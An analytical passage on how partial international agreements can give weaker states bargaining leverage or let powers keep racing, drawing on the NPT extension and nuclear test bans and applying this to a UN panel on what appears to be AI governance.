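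Partial agreements can also give weaker countries something to bargain with. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. The nuclear powers wanted to make it permanent. As part of the package, they agreed to finish negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996. They met the deadline. The ban has never entered into force, but most of them had stopped testing by the end of that year.

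Critics reply that partial rules let governments look responsible while they continue to race. Wilkinson and colleagues fear that recent efforts are "documenting this reality, instead of shaping it". The 1963 test ban, for example, ended most of the fallout that had worried the public, which removed much of the pressure to stop testing altogether. Carve-outs may also become standard, because once several agreements have excluded defence, a government that wants the next one to cover it has to justify changing the usual wording.

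Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether weaker states can still withhold something the leading states want. In 1995 they could refuse to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. The General Assembly's decision on the Dialogue and the panel from September 2027 gives supporters of stronger rules a chance to ask for more, but they have less to bargain with because the United States didn't want the panel. They would have more influence over the United States if they linked the decision to something it values, such as their cooperation in protecting chip supplies.
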